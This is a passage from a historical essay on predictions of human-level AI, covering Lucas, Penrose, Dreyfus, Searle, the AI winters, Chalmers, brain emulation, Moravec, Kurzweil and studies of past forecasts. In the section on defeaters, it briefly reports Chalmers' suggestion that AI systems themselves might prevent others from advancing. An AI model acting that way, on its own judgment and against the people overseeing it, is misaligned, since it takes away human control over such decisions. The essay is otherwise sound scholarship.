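5. But if I am F, I am also F′. Then F′ both can and cannot establish the statement, which is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

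A contradiction shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Penrose rejected the first assumption. Chalmers rejected the second, and argued that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubted that mathematicians are sound at all. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, for example, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose answered that such mistakes are correctable and that only the truths mathematicians regard as "unassailable" count. McDermott thought this too vague to rescue the argument, and it is hard to see how a mathematician in 1885 could have told which of the results he was certain of were unassailable.

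Penrose went on to propose that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and that understanding it will take new physics. Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to matter much before a neuron fires. If Penrose is right, no ordinary computer can do what a brain does, but an engineer who understood the new physics might still build something that could.

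Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

### Dreyfus on common sense

Dreyfus knew much more than Lucas about what programs were doing. The RAND Corporation, the Californian research institute where Newell and Simon had done much of their work, hired him as a consultant to evaluate that work. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) complained that philosophers were debating whether robots could fall in love when nobody had checked whether a program could read a sentence.

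In game playing, problem solving and translation he found the same pattern of early success on easy cases, then excitement, then a stall. Pattern recognition had not had even the easy successes, and he thought the other three fields depended on it for progress. He also collected missed deadlines. Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved theorems in geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. In 1957 the linguist Erwin Reifler promised that in about two years a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimates were five years, and in 1963 another specialist expected machines to manage only very uniform print, such as typewriting, in the foreseeable future. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine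 translation over ten years, and programs still could not use context to choose the right word.

Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause, a belief that thinking consists of separate steps applied to separate facts. In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he divided this belief into four assumptions:

- the brain works like a set of on/off switches;
- the mind follows formal rules, whatever the brain is made of;
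- people can put all knowledge into formal rules, even if the mind doesn't use them;
- the world consists of independent facts that separate symbols can stand for.

AI researchers could drop the first two and carry on. An aeroplane doesn't flap its wings, and a program need not think as people do. The third and fourth matter more for a forecast, and Dreyfus's case against them, which he had mostly made by 1965, goes roughly as follows:

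1. A digital program can use only facts and rules that are explicit and unambiguous.
2. In everyday life there is no limit to the facts that might turn out to matter.
3. A program that checks all of them never finishes, and a program that rules some out in advance will sometimes rule out the decisive one.
4. A second program that decides what is relevant needs its own rule for telling the essential from the inessential, and so does the program that supplies that rule, without end.
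5. People avoid this because facts they are not attending to can still change how a situation looks to them.

His example was betting on horses. A program given each horse's age, jockey and past results might do better than the average tipster. But the result might depend on a horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a recent quarrel between jockey and owner. Nobody could list every such possibility beforehand, yet a person who hears about the quarrel sees at once that it matters.

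Understanding language poses a similar problem. The meanings of the words in a sentence depend on each other, so a program that must settle each word's meaning before it can settle any other never settles any of them. People leave the meanings slightly vague and make them only as precise as they need to be.

Step 3 sets too high a standard for the machine. Most people at the racetrack don't know about the goldenrod either, and a program needs to do only as well as they do. Step 1 has a more serious problem. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are good. It can weigh thousands of cues at once, and nobody has to write a rule for which of them are relevant. The numbers are explicit, but none of them is a fact about horses. Dreyfus had read about an early program, by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler, that generated its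 own features for recognising patterns, but he dismissed it as rigid enumeration.

He accepted that brains probably obey the laws of physics and chemistry, so people ought to be able to build a device that works like one, and a digital computer could in principle simulate the device. He thought such a simulation useless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. In the long run he expected "non-digital automata" to do what digital computers could not.

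Dreyfus also made a forecast for each kind of intelligent activity, which people can now check:

| Kind of activity | His examples | His forecast for digital computers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by repetition | Looking up words one at a time | Possible | Already done |
| Simple and formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading typed pages | Possible | Correct |
| Complex and formal | Chess, Go | Possible only to a small extent | Wrong; programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go professional in 2016 |
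| Informal | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | Impossible | Wrong; neural networks on digital computers do all three, though not without errors |

Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus was often right and for the right reasons, particularly about ambiguity and about how differently people and computers work. They thought his main mistake was taking his predictions to extremes, as when he wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do. By 2014 computers had surpassed every human at chess, produced understandable translations and won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI's goals were impossible, which Armstrong and colleagues dismissed as reinterpretation. The 1965 paper partly supports him, since it set the limit for digital computers and not for machines in general, although everyone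 was using digital computers then and still is.

Wollowski (2024), in a set of teaching slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the four fields in which Dreyfus had found stagnation and rated neural networks above people in all but problem solving. A slide is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and problem solving has become less clear an exception since May 2024. Wollowski more usefully observed that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, uses pattern recognition to evaluate board positions. Dreyfus had said that chess players "zero in" on a promising part of the board before they start to calculate, and that programs could not do this.

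### The game he lost

Dreyfus reported that a chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and that no program yet played even amateur chess. *MacHack Attack*, a history on a chess website, turns this into an assertion that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. In the best-known story about Dreyfus, he said a computer could never play chess and then lost to one.

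His forecast was still too pessimistic. He wrote that because a program has to discard some moves without examining them, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He was describing a practical limit, since he allowed that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. The best human players no longer have any realistic chance against the best programs.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack VI, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005) gives the program's tournament rating that year as 1400, the level of a good high-school player. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack VI" (1967) annotated* (2017) records that Dreyfus later called himself a rank amateur. But in an interview quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt said that Dreyfus had considered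 himself a strong player, though not world class.

The defeat was evidence against Dreyfus's suggestion that programs were close to their limit, because they had improved from beginner to high-school standard in a few years. It had no bearing on his argument about common sense, since the best chess move depends only on the position on the board. It also didn't support Simon's prediction that a computer would be world champion by that year, because a rating of 1400 was far below championship level.

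The argument was bad-tempered on both sides. Dreyfus had compared AI researchers to alchemists, and to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the Moon. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In a chapter headed "Liars?", he asks whether Simon had hidden his program's difficulties.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 Searle granted, for the sake of argument, that a machine could do everything Dreyfus had said it could not. He imagined a program that holds a written conversation in Chinese as well as a native speaker does. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with the program written out on paper as instructions he can follow. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the instructions direct and passes these back as answers. He is doing everything that a computer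 does when it runs the program, but he doesn't understand Chinese, and nobody else is in the room who could. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

The usual reply is that the man, the instructions and the notes form a system that may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands it although no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions, work outdoors and still not understand a word. His critics say that the memorised program would then be a second system in the same head. Both sides are relying on intuition about a case that nobody has experienced, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the thought experiment an "intuition pump".

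Forecasts of what machines will do don't depend on whether machines understand. Searle explicitly said that a computer might behave in every way like a human being and still understand nothing. The surveys define HLMI by whether machines can accomplish tasks, so a room that answered every question correctly would pass whether or not anything in it understood Chinese.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew some testable predictions from the intuitions behind the argument. One was that AI built from hand-written symbols would fail, because its designers mistook labels for understanding. SHRDLU, a program of the early 1970s, could pick up a big red block in its own small world when told to, but it could not connect the words "red" and "block" to anything outside that world. Armstrong and colleagues count this prediction as correct because researchers moved away from that approach.

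Another was that, if two teams raced to pass the Turing test, one with standard programming on a computer and the other with brain-like components, the second would be more likely to win. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues thought it too early to judge. Since then GPT-4.5 has passed a five-minute version on ordinary digital chips, which looks like a win for the first team. But GPT-4.5 is a neural network, a design loosely based on the brain, so Searle's supporters could argue that the result partly supports them.

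### Two rounds of money and disappointment

The U.S. government largely stopped funding machine translation after a National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation.

The head of Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to review AI. Lighthill had no previous acquaintance with the field, and he described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He was scathing about the work meant to connect the two, on robots and general problem-solving programs, which he thought had delivered far less than its supporters promised. He blamed much of this shortfall on the combinatorial explosion.

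The Council published Lighthill's survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments by four scientists, including Michie. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, complained that Lighthill listed many authors but did not refer to any specific papers. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion since the 1950s, but Lighthill was right that they had not found a general way round it. The Council cut its support, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI groups. In the United States, the defence research agency also cut back in the mid-1970s, under pressure from Congress to pay for directly military work. People later called this period the first "AI winter".

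Funding returned around 1980 because of expert systems, programs built on the same idea as the chemistry program DENDRAL. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as "if this, then that" rules. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

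Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, had the most ambitious aims. It was a ten-year government plan to develop computers that would run many processors in parallel, reason by logic, converse in ordinary language and translate. In response, Britain set up the £350 million Alvey programme, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, put about a billion dollars into extra computing research over ten years.

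The Japanese engineers built parallel machines that carried out logical inference, but when the project ended in 1992, after spending about $400 million, the machines could not converse or translate as planned. Industry had little use for them because ordinary computers had become so fast. Competition from ordinary computers had already ruined the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI software, which collapsed in 1987. Expert systems disappointed more slowly. XCON grew to thousands of rules that staff had to keep revising as the products changed, and expert systems tended to fail without warning on cases their developers had not foreseen. Many went on doing useful work, but companies stopped expecting them to grow into anything more general, and the second AI winter followed.

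### What the failures were evidence of

The setbacks are good evidence that the methods were inadequate. Chess programs, translation programs and expert systems all struggled because somebody had to write down beforehand what would matter. Dreyfus predicted this difficulty in 1965, years before most of the spending on expert systems.

These failures are much weaker evidence about other methods. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described AI as having had two schools from early on. One manipulated symbols by logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other simulated networks of neurons, used statistics and took learning as its model. The symbolic school dominated in these decades, so the failures mostly came from attempts to use its methods. Neural networks had not succeeded by 1994 either, but computers were then far too slow to train networks as large as those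 that later worked.

How much the missed dates say about whether human-level AI is possible depends on how confident a person had been about the dates. Take two people in 1957 who both thought it 90% likely that human-level AI would arrive eventually. The first, an optimist like Simon, was also 90% sure that if it ever came it would come by 1994. When it did not, the chance that it would still come fell to

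(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.47

The second gave it only a 20% chance of coming by 1994 if it ever came. For that person the figure fell to

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) = 0.88

The failures should therefore have made optimists doubt the whole enterprise, but they gave people who had always expected a long wait little reason to change their minds. Most respondents to the 1972 poll expected a long wait.

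None of the four critics showed that the aim was impossible, and none quite claimed to. Lucas allowed that people might build a mind, but he would not have called it a machine. Dreyfus expected non-digital machines to succeed eventually, and Penrose objected specifically to computation. Searle thought that brains are themselves machines of a special kind. Critics since 2022 have offered new arguments for impossibility, but the older arguments do not rule out every form of human-level AI.

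Later systems have tested Dreyfus's argument most severely, because he said which tasks digital computers would fail at. He was right that hand-written rules would not be enough for those tasks, but wrong that no digital computer could do them. Penrose's argument is harder to test. It implies that mathematicians can see some truths that a given computer can't reach, but those truths may not include any theorem that anyone needs. Searle's 1980 argument can't be tested by performance, and it would be unaffected even if a computer did every job in the world.

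## The argument that it is only a question of when, 1988 to 2014

From the late 1980s, several roboticists, futurists and philosophers argued that people would very probably build a machine as capable as themselves, because the human brain is already a working example of such intelligence. Some of them also named a date, usually by extrapolating the falling price of computers. The argument could be right even if all those dates were wrong.

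### Copying the brain

The most careful statement came from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He was mainly interested in whether human-level machines would go on to build far more intelligent ones, but he first had to argue that human-level machines would exist. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
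2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough that the simulation behaves roughly as the brain would. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow, because if every possible obstacle counted as a defeater, the conclusion that AI will arrive unless there are defeaters would be trivially true.

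Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and affect each other in lawful ways, as the parts of every other organ seem to. The arguments of Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose do little to weaken this premise, because he did not require the AI to be an ordinary computer. A critic who rejects the premise has to claim that something non-physical influences the brain in a way that nobody can copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical. He saw little evidence for this stronger claim, though he did not consider the matter entirely settled.

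The premise that we will be able to emulate the brain is the hardest to defend. Chalmers reasoned that the brain consists of microscopic physical processes, which a simulation can follow as closely as anyone likes. This makes emulation possible in principle but doesn't show that it is feasible. Simulating every molecule might need a computer that nobody could ever build, so "before long" depends on a much coarser copy being good enough. Chalmers also pointed to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight, but there he was extrapolating from a trend.

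An emulated brain would be AI almost by definition, since a simulation that did not behave like a brain would not count as an emulation. Searle would object that the emulation might still understand nothing. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, as the surveys do.

The conclusion also relies on a general principle that people who can do something, want to do it enough and are in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Chalmers admitted that there is no sharp line between unfavourable circumstances and never having had the ability. Suppose an emulation were technically possible but would cost more than the world produces in a year. One person could call the cost a defeater and another could say that the second premise was false, though both would be describing the same future without AI.

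### What a copy would require

Two years earlier, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, had described what an emulation would require. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin sections and scan them. Software would trace the cells and their connections, and a computer would run the resulting model. Researchers would need to know how the brain's small parts act on each other, but not how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom saw this as an advantage over ordinary AI research, where nobody had a clear way to measure how far they were from success.

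The plan relies on what they called scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the workings stop mattering. An engineer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its logic and ignoring the currents in its wires. By contrast, nobody can predict turbulent flow without simulating its smallest motions. If the brain is like turbulence in this respect, emulation is infeasible.

In an informal poll, most workshop participants put the necessary detail somewhere between individual firing neurons and the chemistry inside each part of a neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for each level and when $1 million would buy it. They used two trends, because supercomputers had been improving faster than ordinary ones:

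| What the model includes | Operations a second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual firing neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemistry of each part of a neuron | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

They concluded that, if electrical detail is enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. A $1 million project would meet that date only if prices follow the supercomputer trend. On the slower trend, a $1 billion project would succeed in 2049, about 19 years before a $1 million one.

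So far the slower trend looks more accurate. By their figures, a $1 billion computer should have reached 10^18 operations a second in about 2008 on the fast trend and 2023 on the slow one. In 2022, Frontier, which cost about $600 million and is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first officially ranked computer to reach that speed.

Scanning has much further to go. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of the electrical and chemical detail that an emulation might need. Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft, and a group at Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has been preparing a revised one.

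### What evolution shows, and to whom

Chalmers's second argument rests on evolution and does not require copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or intelligence of its own. People have both, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a similar point in 1976 by comparing AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

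*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes two ways engineers could follow evolution in producing human-level intelligence. They could rerun something like evolution on a computer, or they could take evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not very hard and solve it some other way.

Rerunning evolution would be enormously expensive. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost from the number of neurons that natural selection has had to work with:

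- about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and giving each of them a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons makes 10^24;
- other animals might raise the total to 10^25;
- nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years, so to replay that history in one year a computer would have to run 10^9 times faster than life;
- a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second.

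Multiplying these gives 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 operations a second. With other assumptions about the detail needed, their estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, so closing a gap of 21 powers of ten would take about 140 years.

An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Natural selection acts mostly on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would lower the estimate by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, so the estimate gives no useful date.

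Treating evolution's success as a sign that the problem is easy is open to another objection. Anyone able to ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. This would be true whether intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000. On this reasoning, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of which is true.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up, find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and have to guess how the coin fell.

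Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times more likely once you learn you are in one of those rooms. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist, which favours tails by 100 to 1 before you see your room number. The two effects cancel, so the chances are even.

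The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. It would outweigh even evidence of a trillion trillion to one against that view. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that some people will object to drawing such a confident conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is no evidence either way, and we have to look for features of the evolutionary record that luck in our own line of descent would not explain.

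One such feature is that complex learning, memory and tool use evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses still developed memory and tool use. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. One crow bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Our existence did not require crows to be clever, so these cases suggest that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain without extraordinary luck.

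They leave open whether it took extraordinary luck to evolve the first nervous system, or to get from a crow's abilities to a person's. Animal brains may also work in ways that cannot be scaled up to human level, just as making a chess program bigger could not turn it into a general intelligence.

The timing of human evolution is further evidence that it probably did not involve a long series of improbable steps. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet completes n hard steps in sequence while it is habitable, the chance that it finishes within a fraction f of the available time is about f^n. Humans appeared after roughly four fifths of Earth's habitable period. The chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%, with seven hard steps and about one in five billion with a hundred.

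This calculation limits the number of hard steps but not how improbable each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would still fit the timing. The physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced this kind of reasoning, had used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did here, we would probably have appeared earlier. There is no particular reason for the time it typically takes to match the lifetime of a star, so he thought it was probably far longer.

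Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. That seems right, especially since engineers can start with the neurons and computers that already exist. But the argument also assumes that engineers could solve a problem that evolution could solve without extreme luck. Anyone not already very confident in AI researchers would have to base that assumption on the record of AI research, which was mixed by 2012, and those who are that confident don't need the evolutionary argument.

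### From the retina to a $1,000 computer

Neither of Chalmers's arguments includes a rate of progress, so neither can support a date more precise than "within centuries". The arguments also don't favour the methods in use at the time. Chalmers doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the program directly, but did not rule out emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at better than even, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades (by 2040).

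Moravec did try to calculate a date. He believed that AI had been held back mainly by slow computers, and that its performance improved as fast as researchers' access to better ones. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. His calculation goes as follows:

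1. The retina reports on about a million points of an image, detecting edges and movement at each, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. So matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. So matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

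The fourth step assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec could instead have scaled up by the number of neurons, as he had in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. His 1998 figures give the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many, so that method would have produced an answer a hundred times smaller.

Moravec checked his estimate of the whole brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when it beat Kasparov, about one thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measurement of the fraction, so almost any result could have passed the check.

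Moravec predicted the date of human-like machines by asking when enough computing power would be cheap. He thought such machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and he set the price of a "brain" at about $1,000. In 1997 a personal computer ran at somewhat over 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and Moravec thought it was now doubling every year.

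| Doubling time | $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS in about |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2027 |
| 2 years | 2037 |

Moravec put the date in the 2020s. A hundredfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power moves that date by only 7 to 13 years, because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. Forecasters who extrapolate hardware can therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still name similar years. The choice of doubling time can move the date more, by up to 20 years.

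The processing power arrived more or less when Moravec expected. In 2022 the chip company Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 4090, that performed about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second and cost $1,600, or a little under $1,000 in 1998 money. These operations are more specialised than the general-purpose instructions Moravec was counting, and the card needs a computer around it, but that is close for a forecast made 24 years ahead. The card has only 24,000 megabytes of memory, however, far short of the 100 million he thought a brain would also need.

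The machines Moravec expected the hardware to make possible do not exist at that price. Nobody can turn a graphics card into a robot with a person's general abilities. *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article he wrote in about 1999, gave 2050 as the date when robot brains would start to rival human intelligence, so he may have expected a long wait between the hardware and the robots.

Moravec was also wrong about who would pay. In 1998 the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he saw little reason to tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. Companies have since spent far more than that on computers for training a single AI system. The reason, which he had noticed in the same article, is that a robot's training can be copied, so a large computer can do the learning once and pass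 on the results to any number of smaller machines.

His explanation for AI's slow start holds up better. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) showed that the computers AI researchers used had stayed at around 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became much cheaper, but researchers went from sharing $10 million machines in the 1960s to working on $10,000 ones in the late 1980s, which cancelled out the gain. He estimated that 1 MIPS is about the brainpower of an insect. If he was right, the failures of those decades are weak evidence of what the same ideas could do on larger machines.

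Not everyone accepted that hardware was the obstacle. McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, maintained in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Chalmers also thought software was the main bottleneck, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. Both sides seem to have been partly right, since researchers have found better algorithms but have also needed vastly more computing power than McCarthy had.

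### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized "the singularity" as a name for the moment when machines overtake people. In 1993 he predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. That is harder to achieve than human-level AI, and a 25-year range conveys the uncertainty better than a single year would. The prediction could still come true by the end of 2030.

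In a 1996 article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, predicted a singularity by 2021. He imagined human-level AIs designing faster computers to run on. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. But this gives a date for the singularity only if one already has a date for human-level AI, which he took from hardware trends. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing the estimate.

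The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the largest audience. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he estimated the brain's capacity by counting connections instead of scaling up the retina:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

This figure is 200 times Moravec's. Kurzweil expected personal computers to reach it around 2020, but the graphics card of 2022 reached less than half a percent of it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2030, and he usually gives the year as 2029. Chalmers said that date relied on estimates of when whole-brain emulation would be possible, and he believed most neuroscientists thought those estimates overoptimistic. Even if the neuroscientists are right about emulation, Kurzweil could still be right about the year, because someone could build human-level AI by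 another method.

His forecasts for earlier years are easier to check. Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the 2014 review of famous AI predictions, twice recruited volunteers online to grade the 1999 book's predictions. He split the text into separate statements, which the volunteers rated true, weakly true, false, weakly false or undecidable. They rated a little over 40% of the 172 statements about 2009 true or weakly true, while Kurzweil had put his own accuracy at 86%. Of the 105 statements about 2019, they rated only about a quarter true or weakly true and about half false.

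Forty percent is respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead, most of which could have failed in many ways. The lower score for 2019 suggests that his method is less accurate further ahead, although the volunteers were not the same both times. Most of the statements were about everyday technology, such as portable computers and speech recognition, so they are only indirect evidence about 2029.

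| Forecast | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974: 10^12 operations a second, with a project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 | Nobody funded the project |
| Moravec, late 1970s: the same power, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s | Supercomputers reached it by 1998, but he had by then raised the requirement |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 operations a second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Early; a $700 graphics card did it in 2017 |
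| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 operations a second for $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly on time for arithmetic, far short on memory |
| Moravec, about 1999: robot brains start to rival human intelligence | 2050 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: a singularity | 2021 | Missed, and withdrawn long before |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a personal computer matches his estimate of the brain | About 2020 | Missed by a factor of hundreds |
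| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010: human-level AI more likely than not | Before 2100 | Open |

### What "inevitable" leaves out

Moravec's first two dates depended on somebody deciding to pay for the computer. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled thinking in 1974 that a few billion dollars and ten years would be enough to build it, and that it would then serve as a platform for evolving the programs. By the end of the decade he saw that no such project was coming, so he moved the date later. By the mid-1980s even a dedicated supercomputer seemed unlikely, and he began asking when the hardware would be cheap enough that nobody would need to make a special decision to buy it. His dates moved by about forty years, largely because governments chose not to buy the machines.

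The words "absent defeaters" in Chalmers's conclusion are easy to miss, but they cover everything people might do to stop human-level AI, which is a problem for anyone who says it is inevitable. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, replying to Chalmers, called superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable", because natural disasters or a lack of motivation could prevent it. Someone who is 95% sure that people could build human-level AI, and 80% sure that nothing will stop them if they can, should put the probability that it ever arrives at 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

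Chalmers thought that the most likely defeaters on the way to superintelligence were motivational, meaning that people, or the AI systems themselves, might not want to take the next step or might prevent others from taking it. But he doubted that prevention could work indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the military academy at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to block such research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

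Competition of this kind makes it harder to stop, but it does not make the outcome inevitable, because competitors can still make choices and reach agreements. An agreement to pause for thirty years, of the sort some people began to call for in the 2020s, would delay human-level AI but might not affect whether it eventually arrives. To rule it out entirely, people would have to keep refusing to build it for as long as anyone could.

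## Collecting and testing the old predictions, 2006 to 2021

Moravec, Kurzweil and Chalmers each argued for a date or range. Other researchers looked for patterns in old predictions, polled people who had never published one, and worked out how far decades of failure should lower expectations. A misread spreadsheet led to the best-known finding from this work, that experts' dates look just like everyone else's.

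### Ninety-five dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions from the literature since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had compiled it. The database included arguments that AI is impossible, but Armstrong and Sotala could get a date for human-level AI from only 95 entries. Their results therefore leave out anyone who said "never".

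Few of the 95 predictors had stated a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year by these rules:

- for a range, he took the midpoint;
- for a year with a 50% chance attached, he took that year;
- for a group of experts, he took the median expert's date;
- for a date that referred only to partial AI or to superintelligence, he used it unchanged, because the list had about as many of one as of the other.

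He also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years". He could read that phrase in a 1980 prediction as a range with its midpoint in 1995 or as a deadline of 2010, a difference of fifteen years.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that the paper counted as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). One cynical explanation is that a researcher who predicts AI in twenty years can claim to be working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can show that the date was wrong.

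Fifteen of the predictions had already failed. The number of years they had allowed for human-level AI to arrive was distributed much as in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala thought this made it likely that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. However, fifteen cases are too few to show much, and similar waits don't imply similar errors, since a prediction that AI was twenty years away could be wrong in 1965 but right in 2009.

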